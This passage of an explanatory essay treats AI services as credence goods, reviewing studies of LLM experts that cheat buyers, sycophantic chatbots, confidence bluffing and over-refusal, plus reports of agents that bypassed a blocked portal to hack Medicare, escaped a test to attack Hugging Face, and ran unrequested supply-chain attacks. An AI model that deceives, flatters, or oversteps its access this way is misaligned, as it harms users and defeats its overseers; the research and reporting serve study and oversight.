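| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Both | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

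Liability worked in every market. Verifiability should have worked equally well, but it did not reduce undertreatment when buyers and sellers were paired at random. Sellers undertreated 60 percent of buyers with big problems under verifiability, compared with 53 percent under no rule. Verifiability helped more when buyers could choose among sellers, but the market still achieved less than half of the possible gains.

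Verifiability failed mainly because only about 4 percent of sellers' offers had equal markups. The most popular prices, 6 and 8, give the seller a profit of 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, so he gains by undertreating. These prices still look fair, because an honest seller and his customer would each earn 3 on average. Even sellers who set equal markups overtreated 40 percent of the buyers with small problems.

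Buyers learned slowly. Among random pairs without liability, 57 percent of buyers whose problem had been solved traded again in the next round, compared with 32 percent of buyers whose seller had undertreated them. These buyers earned about 1 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have collected by staying out. Like the participants in the AI lemons experiment, they got feedback after every round, which many AI users lack.

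In random pairs with no rule, 27 percent of sellers supplied the right treatment in all sixteen rounds, and a similar share always supplied the cheap one. The theory that sellers are purely selfish thus predicts too much cheating, but there were too few honest sellers to make buying worthwhile for the average buyer.

### Fraud outside the laboratory

In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, a field experiment on dentists, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) found that 28 percent of treatment recommendations involved overtreatment. The US Department of Transportation estimated in an older survey, cited by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Neither figure measures fraud alone, since an expert can also recommend needless work out of caution or by mistake.

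The evidence that experts respond to profit gives clearer support for the incentives in the model. Dulleck and colleagues cite research by Toshiaki Iizuka on Japanese doctors who both prescribed and sold drugs. After he controlled for patients' health, the markup on drugs still influenced what the doctors prescribed. Countries that separate doctors from pharmacies remove this incentive.

Knowledge may protect customers too. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. Doctors and their families may recognise needless surgery, or surgeons may hesitate to recommend it to them. But they may also be healthier or less willing to accept the risks of surgery, so the difference does not measure overtreatment exactly.

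### People buying from AI experts

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the role of expert seller. The one-round market used the numbers from the worked example. About 300 people acted as experts and 305 bought from them. Roughly 600 others bought from LLM experts, and another 610 took part in markets where human experts could delegate their decisions to an LLM. All were Americans recruited online who had passed a test of the rules that about 60 percent of candidates failed.

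Human experts were more honest than the theory predicts. About 30 percent planned to cheat at least one of their four potential buyers, whichever rule applied. The LLM was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is now old. Erlei instructed it to maximise the earnings of the human expert it represented. When no rule applied, it always supplied the cheap treatment and charged the high price.

Some versions of the LLM also received records of 300 earlier decisions, either from simulated markets between LLMs or from the market between people. These were the results with no rule in force.

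| Experts | Buyers who entered | Income of four buyers | Income of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 66% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| LLM with instructions only | 44% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| LLM with records of LLM markets | 50% | −0.8 | 10.0 |
| LLM with records of human markets | 47% | −0.3 | 9.3 |

Four buyers who all stayed out would have earned 6.4 together, more than buyers earned with any version of the LLM. The LLM with instructions alone charged 5, so a buyer who entered could expect to break even. The two versions with records charged 7, and their buyers lost 2 on average. Buyers were right to trust the LLM less than human experts, but nearly half still trusted it too much.

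Experts who handed their work to an LLM earned more even though fewer buyers came. Human experts therefore had a financial reason to use one, even though it made the market as a whole poorer. But the LLM set essentially the same prices for all four sellers, so buyers could not switch to a cheaper or more honest one. Buyers might have fared better in a market with several different models.

Under verifiability, the LLM with records of human markets copied people's tendency to set equal markups. It charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, and 67 percent of buyers entered, compared with roughly half for the other versions. It then gave everyone the cheap treatment, although it would have earned just as much from the expensive one. The theory assumes that an expert who earns the same either way is honest, so the equal markups should have reassured buyers, but here they were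 misleading.

Liability guaranteed that sellers would solve the problem, and it brought between 77 and 78 percent of buyers into the market, whether the expert was a person or an LLM. It did not guarantee a low price or determine how buyers and experts shared the gains. The LLM given only instructions charged 8, which left four buyers with 7.6 and the experts with 12.4. The version given records of LLM markets charged 6, and its buyers earned 13.7, compared with 10.1 from human experts.

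### Disclosing what the LLM is for

Erlei also let human experts decide whether to delegate to the LLM, and a large majority did. Every expert made this decision under two conditions. In one, the LLM was instructed to maximise the expert's own earnings. In the other, the expert could choose its instructions from four options: maximise the expert's own earnings, maximise the joint earnings of buyer and seller, consider only fairness between the two, or follow no stated objective. The first two were the most popular, while about 20 percent chose fairness. A small majority chose an objective that took the buyer's earnings into account.

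Disclosing these instructions changed which LLMs buyers chose. With no rule in force and the objectives hidden, 53 percent of buyers chose an LLM that served only its owner, perhaps because it charged less than the others. When buyers could see the objectives, only 11 percent chose it, and the share choosing the LLM that maximised joint earnings rose from 20 to 58 percent. Overall entry rose from 66 to 80 percent. The average buyer's income rose from 1.7 to 2.9, while the average expert's barely changed.

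Disclosure also protected buyers when every LLM served only its owner. The share of buyers who entered the market fell from 70 to 56 percent, but the average buyer's income rose from 1.2 to 2.1 because more people avoided a bad deal. The average expert's income fell from 1.9 to 1.1, so experts whose LLMs serve only them have good reason to keep the instructions secret.

These results support the dollar-vote argument if buyers can see whom the LLM serves, since people who could see this rewarded sellers for serving them. That condition is demanding. The experiment guaranteed that the disclosed instruction was the one the LLM received, but a real provider could publish one instruction and use another. Erlei suggests that disclosure may need some regulation before buyers can rely on it. The experts also chose their instructions without knowing that buyers might see them. If they had known, more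 of them might have chosen the generous objectives, whether or not they cared about the buyer.

### AI agents on both sides

A customer who cannot judge an expert might send an AI agent to choose one for her. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested this in simulations where GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, played every buyer and every seller. They ran 50 one-round markets for each combination of rule and seller's objective, and 15 markets per combination in a sixteen-round version.

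In one round with no rule, buyers entered only when the sellers' objective was to maximise joint earnings. Those sellers charged 2 and 6 on average, which left them no profit if they treated buyers honestly. With liability, every buyer entered. Sellers whose objective was to maximise their own earnings, or who had no stated objective, planned to cheat whenever the rules allowed it.

The buyers' choices under verifiability were odd. Sellers with no stated objective charged an average of 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, and every buyer entered. These prices gave markups of 2 and 1, so the sellers had a reason to undertreat, and they did. A buyer who anticipated this would have expected to earn 1 by entering, less than by staying out. Self-interested sellers charged 5 and 9, which made the markups equal and removed the reason to undertreat, but no buyer entered.

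Erlei and Meub suggest that buyers in the second case did not trust an indifferent seller to be honest. That distrust would have been justified, because these sellers also planned to undertreat. But distrustful buyers should have refused prices of 4 and 7 as well. A habit of entering when prices are low explains both choices, and it fits Erlei and Meub's general conclusion that LLM buyers looked at price and ignored the incentives that markups create.

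Over sixteen rounds, more buyers entered the market, but sellers did not become honest. In markets with self-interested sellers and no rule, prices fell quickly and almost every buyer was entering by the fourth round, yet sellers still planned to undertreat nearly everyone with a big problem. When buyers could not recognise individual sellers, total income averaged about 15 per round out of a possible 24.

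That total is higher than the 12 in the worked example when every seller undertreats. The fraud rates record what each seller intended to do to every buyer, including buyers who went elsewhere, so they may overstate the fraud that buyers suffered.

When sellers were self-interested, buyers earned less if they could recognise individual sellers, even though this should have helped them avoid the cheats. Four buyers who could recognise sellers earned a total of 55 over sixteen rounds, compared with 160 when sellers were anonymous and 102 if they had all stayed out of the market. When sellers had no stated objective, recognition raised the buyers' total from 103 to 184. The agents evidently did not use what they knew about individual sellers in any consistent way.

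Low prices also concentrated buyers among fewer sellers. In the markets with neither verifiability nor recognisable sellers, a seller with any customers served about three of the four buyers, compared with about 1.5 in the experiment with students. If real buying agents behaved like this, a provider could win most of a market by cutting its price and spending less on quality that the agents don't examine.

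Simulations with one model cannot establish how AI agents in general will behave. In fifty runs of GPT-5.1, the same model makes every decision under nearly the same instructions, so the runs are not comparable to fifty different people. More runs would measure that model's behavior under those instructions more precisely, but they would not show how another model behaves. Erlei notes that wording can also affect an LLM's choices, especially the prices it sets.

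The two papers show that results can vary greatly between models. Erlei ran similar one-round simulations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as both buyer and seller. Without liability, no buyer ever entered, even when sellers maximised joint earnings. In that last case, GPT-5.1 buyers in the other paper entered almost every time. A company that chose a buying agent based on tests of one model could badly misjudge how another would behave.

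A simulation can still disprove a general claim, such as that an AI agent that understands a market's rules will be a careful buyer. GPT-5.1 answered all the test questions about the rules correctly but, as a buyer, repeatedly accepted offers that those rules made unprofitable. Both models planned to cheat when they had no stated objective and the rules permitted fraud, and both entered every market with liability. In those markets, though, the software made it impossible for a seller to leave a problem unsolved, which no court can do.

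## Can users tell when an AI is wrong or dishonest?

In the laboratory markets, buyers learned after every round how their purchase had turned out. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, withheld this information from some of their 1,263 online participants. Participants had a minute to estimate the number of dots in an image, which was too short to count them, since each image contained between 942 and 3,084. In each of sixteen rounds, they guessed, saw an algorithm's estimate, and guessed again. Both guesses earned more money the closer they were to the true number.

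The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas and scaled the count up to the whole image. It always underestimated the total because it sampled only the edges, where the dots were sparser. In the first round, it estimated about 600 dots when there were about 1,600.

Participants who received no other help revised their guesses towards the algorithm's estimate in every round. In the first round, their initial guesses differed from the estimate by an average factor of about 3.6, and their revised guesses by 1.8. In the last round, the factors were 2.0 and 1.6. So they did not learn to discount the advice over the sixteen rounds. Even people whose first guess fell between the algorithm's estimate and the truth moved towards the estimate, away from the right answer. Some participants commented afterwards that the algorithm's estimates were too low, while another thought they were too high.

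These people were not necessarily gullible. The typical first guess in the opening round was only about 400, even further from the truth than the algorithm's estimate. Following the algorithm therefore helped many participants and hurt others, and without the true answers they had no good way to tell whether it had helped them.

### What explanations and answers taught

Some participants also saw an explanation of how the algorithm worked, with squares on the image marking the areas it had sampled. They followed the algorithm's advice less, but their guesses did not improve. The explanation could show them that the estimate was biased, but it did not give them a better estimate, and some replaced a poor one with a worse one of their own.

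Telling participants the true number after each round did help them rely less on the algorithm and guess more accurately. But Biermann and colleagues doubt that these participants understood the algorithm any better. Someone who knows the last image had 1,500 dots can see that the next one has about twice as many, and no longer needs the advice.

The first version of the paper concluded that explanations made people's guesses worse. This effect shrank sharply when the researchers excluded implausibly small guesses, so the later version, *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), concludes only that explanations did not improve guesses and may have made them worse. It also puts less weight on the claim that algorithmic advice is a credence good, because that result depends heavily on the task.

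The later version adds a more hopeful result from another 302 people, who received both the explanation and the true answers. The same algorithm was accurate on half of their images because the dots were evenly spread. They followed it more closely on those images and less closely on the others. People can therefore learn when to trust a tool, at least if they know how it works and regularly see the right answer. Chatbot users often have neither advantage, and a chatbot's errors are less regular than those of an algorithm that always guesses low.

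*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) examines what people will pay for advice they have not yet received. Participants could buy stock price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts or other participants, under a procedure that gave them a reason to state truthfully what the advice was worth to them. They offered the most for the algorithm's forecasts, which were no better than the others, so they rewarded the algorithm for a reputation that its forecasts did not justify. They also paid too much for advice in general.

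### Sounding sure

A customer who cannot check an answer may judge it by how confident the system seems. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, but only 79 percent of their answers were right. A user who relied on that figure would expect 12 wrong answers in every hundred and get 21. The models' confidence also changed less than their accuracy as questions became harder, so it was a poorer warning of errors on hard questions, where users most need one.

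*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that users respond to indicators of a chatbot's confidence in each answer. Before participants learned whether the answers were correct, they generally rated those marked as high-confidence more favourably, though the effects were small. Afterwards, they lost more trust over wrong answers marked as high-confidence than over correct answers marked as doubtful.

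This gives a provider a reason to bluff when few users check. Suppose that sounding sure raises a user's rating of every answer by 1 point, that one answer in five is wrong, and that each confident error she discovers lowers her rating by 10 points. Bluffing then raises her ratings overall as long as she checks fewer than half of the answers.

How often people check answers therefore matters. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 people's experiences with answers in which a model had made things up, cites earlier evidence that users often judge an answer by how plausible it sounds instead of verifying it. The participants adjusted their trust to the situation, which would protect them if they could recognise when a model is likely to be wrong.

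### How flattery changes people's judgement

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user regardless of the merits. A sycophantic system can be dishonest without saying anything false about the outside world, for instance by praising a decision it has reason to think was bad.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often 11 leading models approved of what their users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for everyday advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and 2,000 Reddit posts in which the writer described a dispute and readers voted that the writer was in the wrong.

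On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, and the relative difference is larger. On the requests for advice, people affirmed 39 percent of the actions, and the models' average was 48 higher. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* puts the gaps for individual models at 38 to 55 percentage points, so the 48 must also be in percentage points and the average model must have affirmed about 87 percent. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of the Reddit disputes and affirmed 47 percent of the harmful or dishonest actions. These rates exclude replies that neither clearly approved nor disapproved.

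The averages hide large differences between models. Google's Gemini sided with the writer in 18 percent of the Reddit disputes, and a model from the Chinese developer Qwen did so in 79 percent. Customers who wanted a more candid adviser could have chosen one if they had known which models were more candid.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI system that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The table compares the people who received approval with those who did not.

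| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with replies said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Participant's own conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received the critical reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received the flattering one. Neither a machine-like tone nor the belief that the reply came from an AI reduced the influence of flattery, although participants trusted a supposed AI less than a supposed person.

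People nevertheless rated the quality of the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the flattering system's competence 6 to 8 percent more and its integrity 6 to 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. A developer that followed these ratings would choose the flattering system, even though it left users less willing to apologise.

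The experiments were limited to participants living in the United States, who reported their intentions after a single session. The study compared approval with disapproval. It had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it cannot separate the effects of flattery and criticism. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who preferred the approving system may have deserved its approval. The imagined disputes are better evidence of bad judgement, since many outsiders had agreed that the person was in the wrong.

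### Training on approval

Developers often train chatbots to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot see an error but can see that an answer agrees with them, the training rewards agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites evidence that data on people's preferences can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful.

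Training models for warmth can similarly make them less accurate. According to *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), models trained to be warm and empathetic became more sycophantic and less reliable. This can happen without a model intending to deceive. Training on approval strengthens whatever raters like, and they can judge an answer's manner more easily than its truth.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it because it flattered users too much. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted it had focused too heavily on short-term user feedback when training the update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers deliberately trained models to flatter after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

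The GPT-4o case supports both sides of the argument about dollar votes. The company followed signals from its users and got a worse model, as the sceptics would predict. But it also reversed the change, so flattery can become too obvious for a developer to keep. Milder flattery is harder to stop this way. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues studied were publicly available, yet on average they took the writer's side in half of the disputes that readers had decided against the writer.

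### Do people simply want to be flattered?

Perhaps users know that a chatbot flatters them and enjoy it. If so, the market gives them what they want, and researchers who call the flattery harmful are substituting their own taste for the users'.

Whether this is right depends on why people choose the flattering system. Suppose two women each quarrel with a sister. One wants sympathy and knows that her assistant always takes her side. The other wants to know whether she should apologise, and believes the assistant's approval is impartial. Both renew their subscriptions, but only the first has an informed preference. The second is mistaken about the quality of what she bought and might switch if she knew how the assistant reached its answer. The sisters lose an apology in either case, but that harm to third parties is separate from whether the customer is informed.

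The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that some people choose a flattering AI without recognising the flattery. Participants often described the flattering system as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which people who knowingly wanted a flatterer would have no reason to do. In the second experiment, the more objective participants thought their adviser was, the more its approval affected them.

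Other evidence suggests that people really do like flattering systems. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging system, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The flattering system won 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have chosen it for how the conversation felt, which they could judge for themselves. Because they had tried the alternatives, their choice was better informed than in most studies, but it was not fully informed, since a short conversation can't reveal the gradual harm to their relationships that the study's title describes.

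Naveed and Fain found a mixture of the two. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini four sets of instructions and tested each version by repeatedly challenging its answers to factual questions. Under this pressure, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 82 percent of the time, the model without special instructions 60 percent, and the most flattering version 9 percent. About 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss policies such as a four-day working week or to get comments on emails they had written.

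Users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and they trusted it less than the ordinary model. Users can hardly be wrong about whether they are satisfied, so those ratings express a preference. But trust is a belief about the system, and users had less trust in the version that was more reliable under pressure. They had little chance to discover that it was more reliable, because a discussion of the working week has no correct answers to check against, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version had commented on them.

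The two versions instructed to flatter earned no better ratings than the ordinary model, which mildly supports the dollar-vote argument. But the ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views 72 percent of the time on one test, and its developer would lose approval by making it as candid as the accurate version.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an informed preference. Its 2,610 participants discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's also said that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and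 well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The warnings about flattery made people trust the system slightly less, think it slightly less objective, and feel slightly less inclined to return. A randomly chosen person who had seen the shorter warning would be less eager to return than a randomly chosen person who had seen no label only about 54 percent of the time.

The warnings also did not reliably change how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The shorter warning may have had a small benefit, but the results rule out a large one. Participants who saw a warning felt just as understood and cared for as those who saw none.

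Most of the flattery's appeal survived the warning, but this may not mean that people want flattery. The banner said only that the chatbot *may* agree with people who are wrong. Users were not told that this chatbot would take their side whatever they had done. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that people readily accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. Someone can therefore read the warning, assume that her own case is the exception, and remain as mistaken as before.

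The researchers told participants only after the study that the AI's sympathy had been part of the experiment. Asking them again at that point whether they wanted to return to the system would have come much closer to measuring an informed preference. If they had still wanted to return, critics of flattery would have a weaker case. The evidence shows that people enjoy feeling understood and that many also mistake approval for impartial advice, but it doesn't show how many would keep a flattering assistant once they knew it was flattering them.

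### When checking is cheap

Some users notice when their assistant flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found growing awareness of the problem among ChatGPT users, some of whom recognised it from the flattering words in its replies. Users changed its settings, asked it to look for gaps and biases in their thinking, or relied on it less, and several switched to a rival that flattered them less. The dollar-vote argument depends on customers switching in this way. But *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* cites research that found users are unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happens. Both findings can be true, because a study of how people respond to flattery they notice does not measure how much they miss.

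Users can check for sycophancy in a minute or two, without any expertise. Researchers test for it by describing the same conflict from both sides and seeing whether the model tells both parties they did nothing wrong. A user who has asked about an argument with her sister can do the same by starting a new conversation and telling the story as her sister would. If the assistant takes her sister's side too, its first verdict was no evidence that she was right. But a user who believes she has already received a fair verdict has little reason to try this.

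Customers who use AI for programming get more frequent feedback on whether it is right. A programmer who runs her tests after each request can see when the answer is wrong, like the participants who learned the true number of dots, so an assistant gains little by calling a broken program excellent. Her choice to subscribe is therefore reasonably informed when it rests on code she tests.

Even when code is tested, an agreeable assistant can contribute to errors that the tests miss. Naveed and Fain cite research by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. If a programmer misunderstands how a tax should apply and her assistant agrees with her, she may build the mistake into both the program and its tests, and the program will pass.

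Professional knowledge can also help people judge an AI's advice, though not reliably. Erlei and colleagues describe research in which doctors performing endoscopies sensibly combined an AI's advice with their own judgement. In another study, radiologists made better decisions when the AI gave a definite signal, but failed to adjust their views properly when the signal was uncertain.

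## Can customers tell whether an AI system is safe?

A quick test can't show a user whether her AI assistant is safe, because a serious failure may happen only once in many thousands of uses. By contrast, she can check for flattery in a minute by describing a dispute from the other person's side and seeing whether the assistant's judgment changes.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI agent does errands online, and once in every 10,000 tasks it does something seriously harmful, such as sending its user's bank details to a fraudster. A customer has given it 1,000 tasks without trouble. If the failure rate is p and each task carries the same independent risk, the chance of n tasks without a failure is

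(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each task, about 90 percent of customers would see no failures in 1,000 tasks, so they could barely distinguish it from a perfectly safe agent by its record.

After n uses without a failure, a customer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". If the failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

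| Uses without a failure | Time needed at 20 uses a day | Failure rate the customer can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 days | Above about 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 50 days | Above about 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | About 4 years | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | About 41 years | Above 1 in 100,000 |

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, and how many patients they studied and for how long. A customer's own experience with an AI system is weak on both counts. If she would notice only one failure in five, four years without a noticed failure rule out only failure rates above 1 in 2,000, and she would need about twenty years to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times, and her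 experience with the old model may not apply to the new one.

The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. A system that has run 1,000 times without failing may fail once in 300 uses or once in a million. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that, in drug regulation, the rule can make a side effect that nobody has observed look more common than it is. A customer who treated the limit as the true rate would avoid safe products along with dangerous ones.

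Failures also aren't spread evenly across users. An average rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every request carries the same small risk, or that one unusual kind of request nearly always goes wrong. In the second case, most customers could use the system for a lifetime without learning anything about the danger.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied this problem from the developer's side. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests before releasing it to people who will send billions. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet produced one. They then used the ten riskiest requests to estimate the risk of the worst request in a much larger set.

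In one comparison, researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For requests about making dangerous substances, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether a model needs more work, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a buyer comparing two products. The method also depends on test requests resembling the ones real users will send.

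### The costs and benefits of safeguards

A developer can make a system safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests, adding a filter that blocks harmful answers, or having an agent ask before it acts. Customers notice the refusals, the delays and any increase in price, but not the accidents these measures prevent.

Suppose a safeguard wrongly refuses one in 200 of a user's requests and prevents one serious harm to her in every 50,000. Count each mistaken refusal as 1 unit of harm, for the annoyance and wasted time, and each serious harm as 1,000. Over 50,000 requests, the refusals add up to 250 units and the safeguard prevents 1,000, so she is much better off with it. But at 20 requests a day, she gets a mistaken refusal every ten days, while the safeguard prevents a serious harm about once in seven years, probably without her knowing. If she judges by experience alone, she will prefer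 a rival that has no safeguard.

An experiment on refusals suggests that users react this way. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several ways of refusing a request with full compliance, and every type of refusal made users think significantly worse of the system. Flat refusals did the most damage, especially to how helpful and satisfying users found the system and how willing they were to use it again. Answering part of the request did the least damage.

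Refusals also displeased users with malicious intentions more than those with harmless ones. A developer that adjusted its model to raise average ratings would therefore be responding partly to complaints from the people its safeguards were meant to stop.

Legitimate customers can have good reason to avoid safeguards too. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safety restrictions hindered the work. It turned to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Hugging Face was an expert customer with an urgent and lawful purpose, and it correctly judged that the restrictions made the American models worse for that job.

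This kind of customer pressure can improve safeguards, since a developer may respond by learning to tell a security analyst from a criminal. But the developer may instead remove the safeguard, which is cheaper. Both changes reduce complaints, so sales and satisfaction ratings won't show which one the developer made.

Customers can judge some kinds of safety by using the system. A customer whose agent deletes her files will probably notice, and she may leave. A school that wants an assistant to refuse certain requests from pupils can test those refusals before it buys. The dollar-vote argument works better for these frequent or easily tested failures than for rare ones.

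### What users look at instead

For *Bridging the Knowledge Gap* (2025), Benk, Wettstein and colleagues interviewed 12 users of large language models and then surveyed 379 people online about what makes such a system trustworthy. Survey respondents rated the importance of safety at 86.6 out of 100 on average, close to privacy at 87.3 and well above performance at 75.8. But they judged safety mainly by how a provider protected their data.

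This is a reasonable concern, since a leak of medical or financial records can do serious harm, but it is a poor guide to other dangers. A provider could strengthen its privacy protections and look safer to these users without making its model any less likely to give dangerous medical advice.

Some interviewees knew how little they could verify. One said that having to log in merely increased their trust, and another could not imagine what an audit of an AI system would involve or who would control it.

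These ratings do not measure willingness to pay for safety, because participants could call both safety and performance important without giving up either. A buyer may have to choose between a safer system and a cheaper or more capable one. An experiment with real prices would come closer, but if participants could not check that the "safer" system was safer, it would measure what they would pay for a claim of safety.

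Even an accurate safety claim is worth less to customers who doubt it. Suppose a customer gives an AI agent 600 tasks a month and a serious failure costs her 500. Cutting the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 spares her 0.03 failures a month, which is worth 15 a month to her. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the provider's claim is true, she will pay at most 7.50 extra a month. A provider that needs an extra 10 a month to cover the cost of the safer system can't sell it to her, even though she would gain from buying it.

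### When the provider does not know either

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching public spending on medicine. It tried to get information from a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the portal blocked the request, the agent hacked in and opened non-public files.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct how OpenAI reported the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the government agency responsible for Medicare, using an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff did not see the message until the following afternoon.

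The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but the company found no evidence that it had seen patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The agent was not for sale and ran inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, so the case is weak evidence about how a customer's agent would behave, though better evidence about how much a developer knows about what its own models do.

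Apparently neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew about the breach for up to eight weeks. OpenAI then knew about it for at least four weeks before the government did. Only this second period fits the usual picture of information asymmetry. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

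Most models of hidden quality assume that the seller knows how good the product is. Akerlof's car owner has learned his car's quality by driving it, and the reliable firm in the model by Zhang and colleagues knows that it is reliable. Some remedies for hidden quality don't work if the seller doesn't know the quality either.

The used-car warranty, for example, cost the seller of a good car 100 on average and the seller of a lemon 600, and it added 400 to the price. A seller who thinks his car is equally likely to be good or a lemon expects the warranty to cost 350, so he will offer it whichever car he has. The buyer still gets compensation if the car breaks down, but he can no longer infer anything about the car's quality from the warranty.

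Serving many customers gives a provider a better chance of learning about rare failures. If one use in 10,000 fails, a provider that handles a billion uses would have about 100,000 failures, while most of its customers would encounter none. But the provider still has to find them. If its monitoring software caught 90 percent of real failures and raised a false alarm on one harmless use in a thousand, it would flag 90,000 real failures and about a million harmless uses. Someone would then have to investigate the alarms to find the roughly 8 percent that were genuine.

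How much a provider knows about its system's failures therefore depends partly on how much it spends on looking for them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it had started after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Providers that search thoroughly and disclose honestly can be at a disadvantage, because they may have more failures to report than a rival that never looked. Customers who compare the two reports could easily prefer the more dangerous system.

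Outsiders sometimes find flaws the developer has missed. In July 2025, specialists at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites on a customer's behalf. They found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access and impersonated the customer on other websites she had logged into.

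Even the specialists first thought nobody could exploit the flaws. They then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. A customer who used the agent every day for shopping would have had no reason to suspect that it could be attacked this way.

### What specialist testers can find

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. In 29.2 percent of simulated security test runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested. Such an attack corrupts software that other programs depend on, so the damage can spread to those programs' users. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite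 being told not to* (2026).

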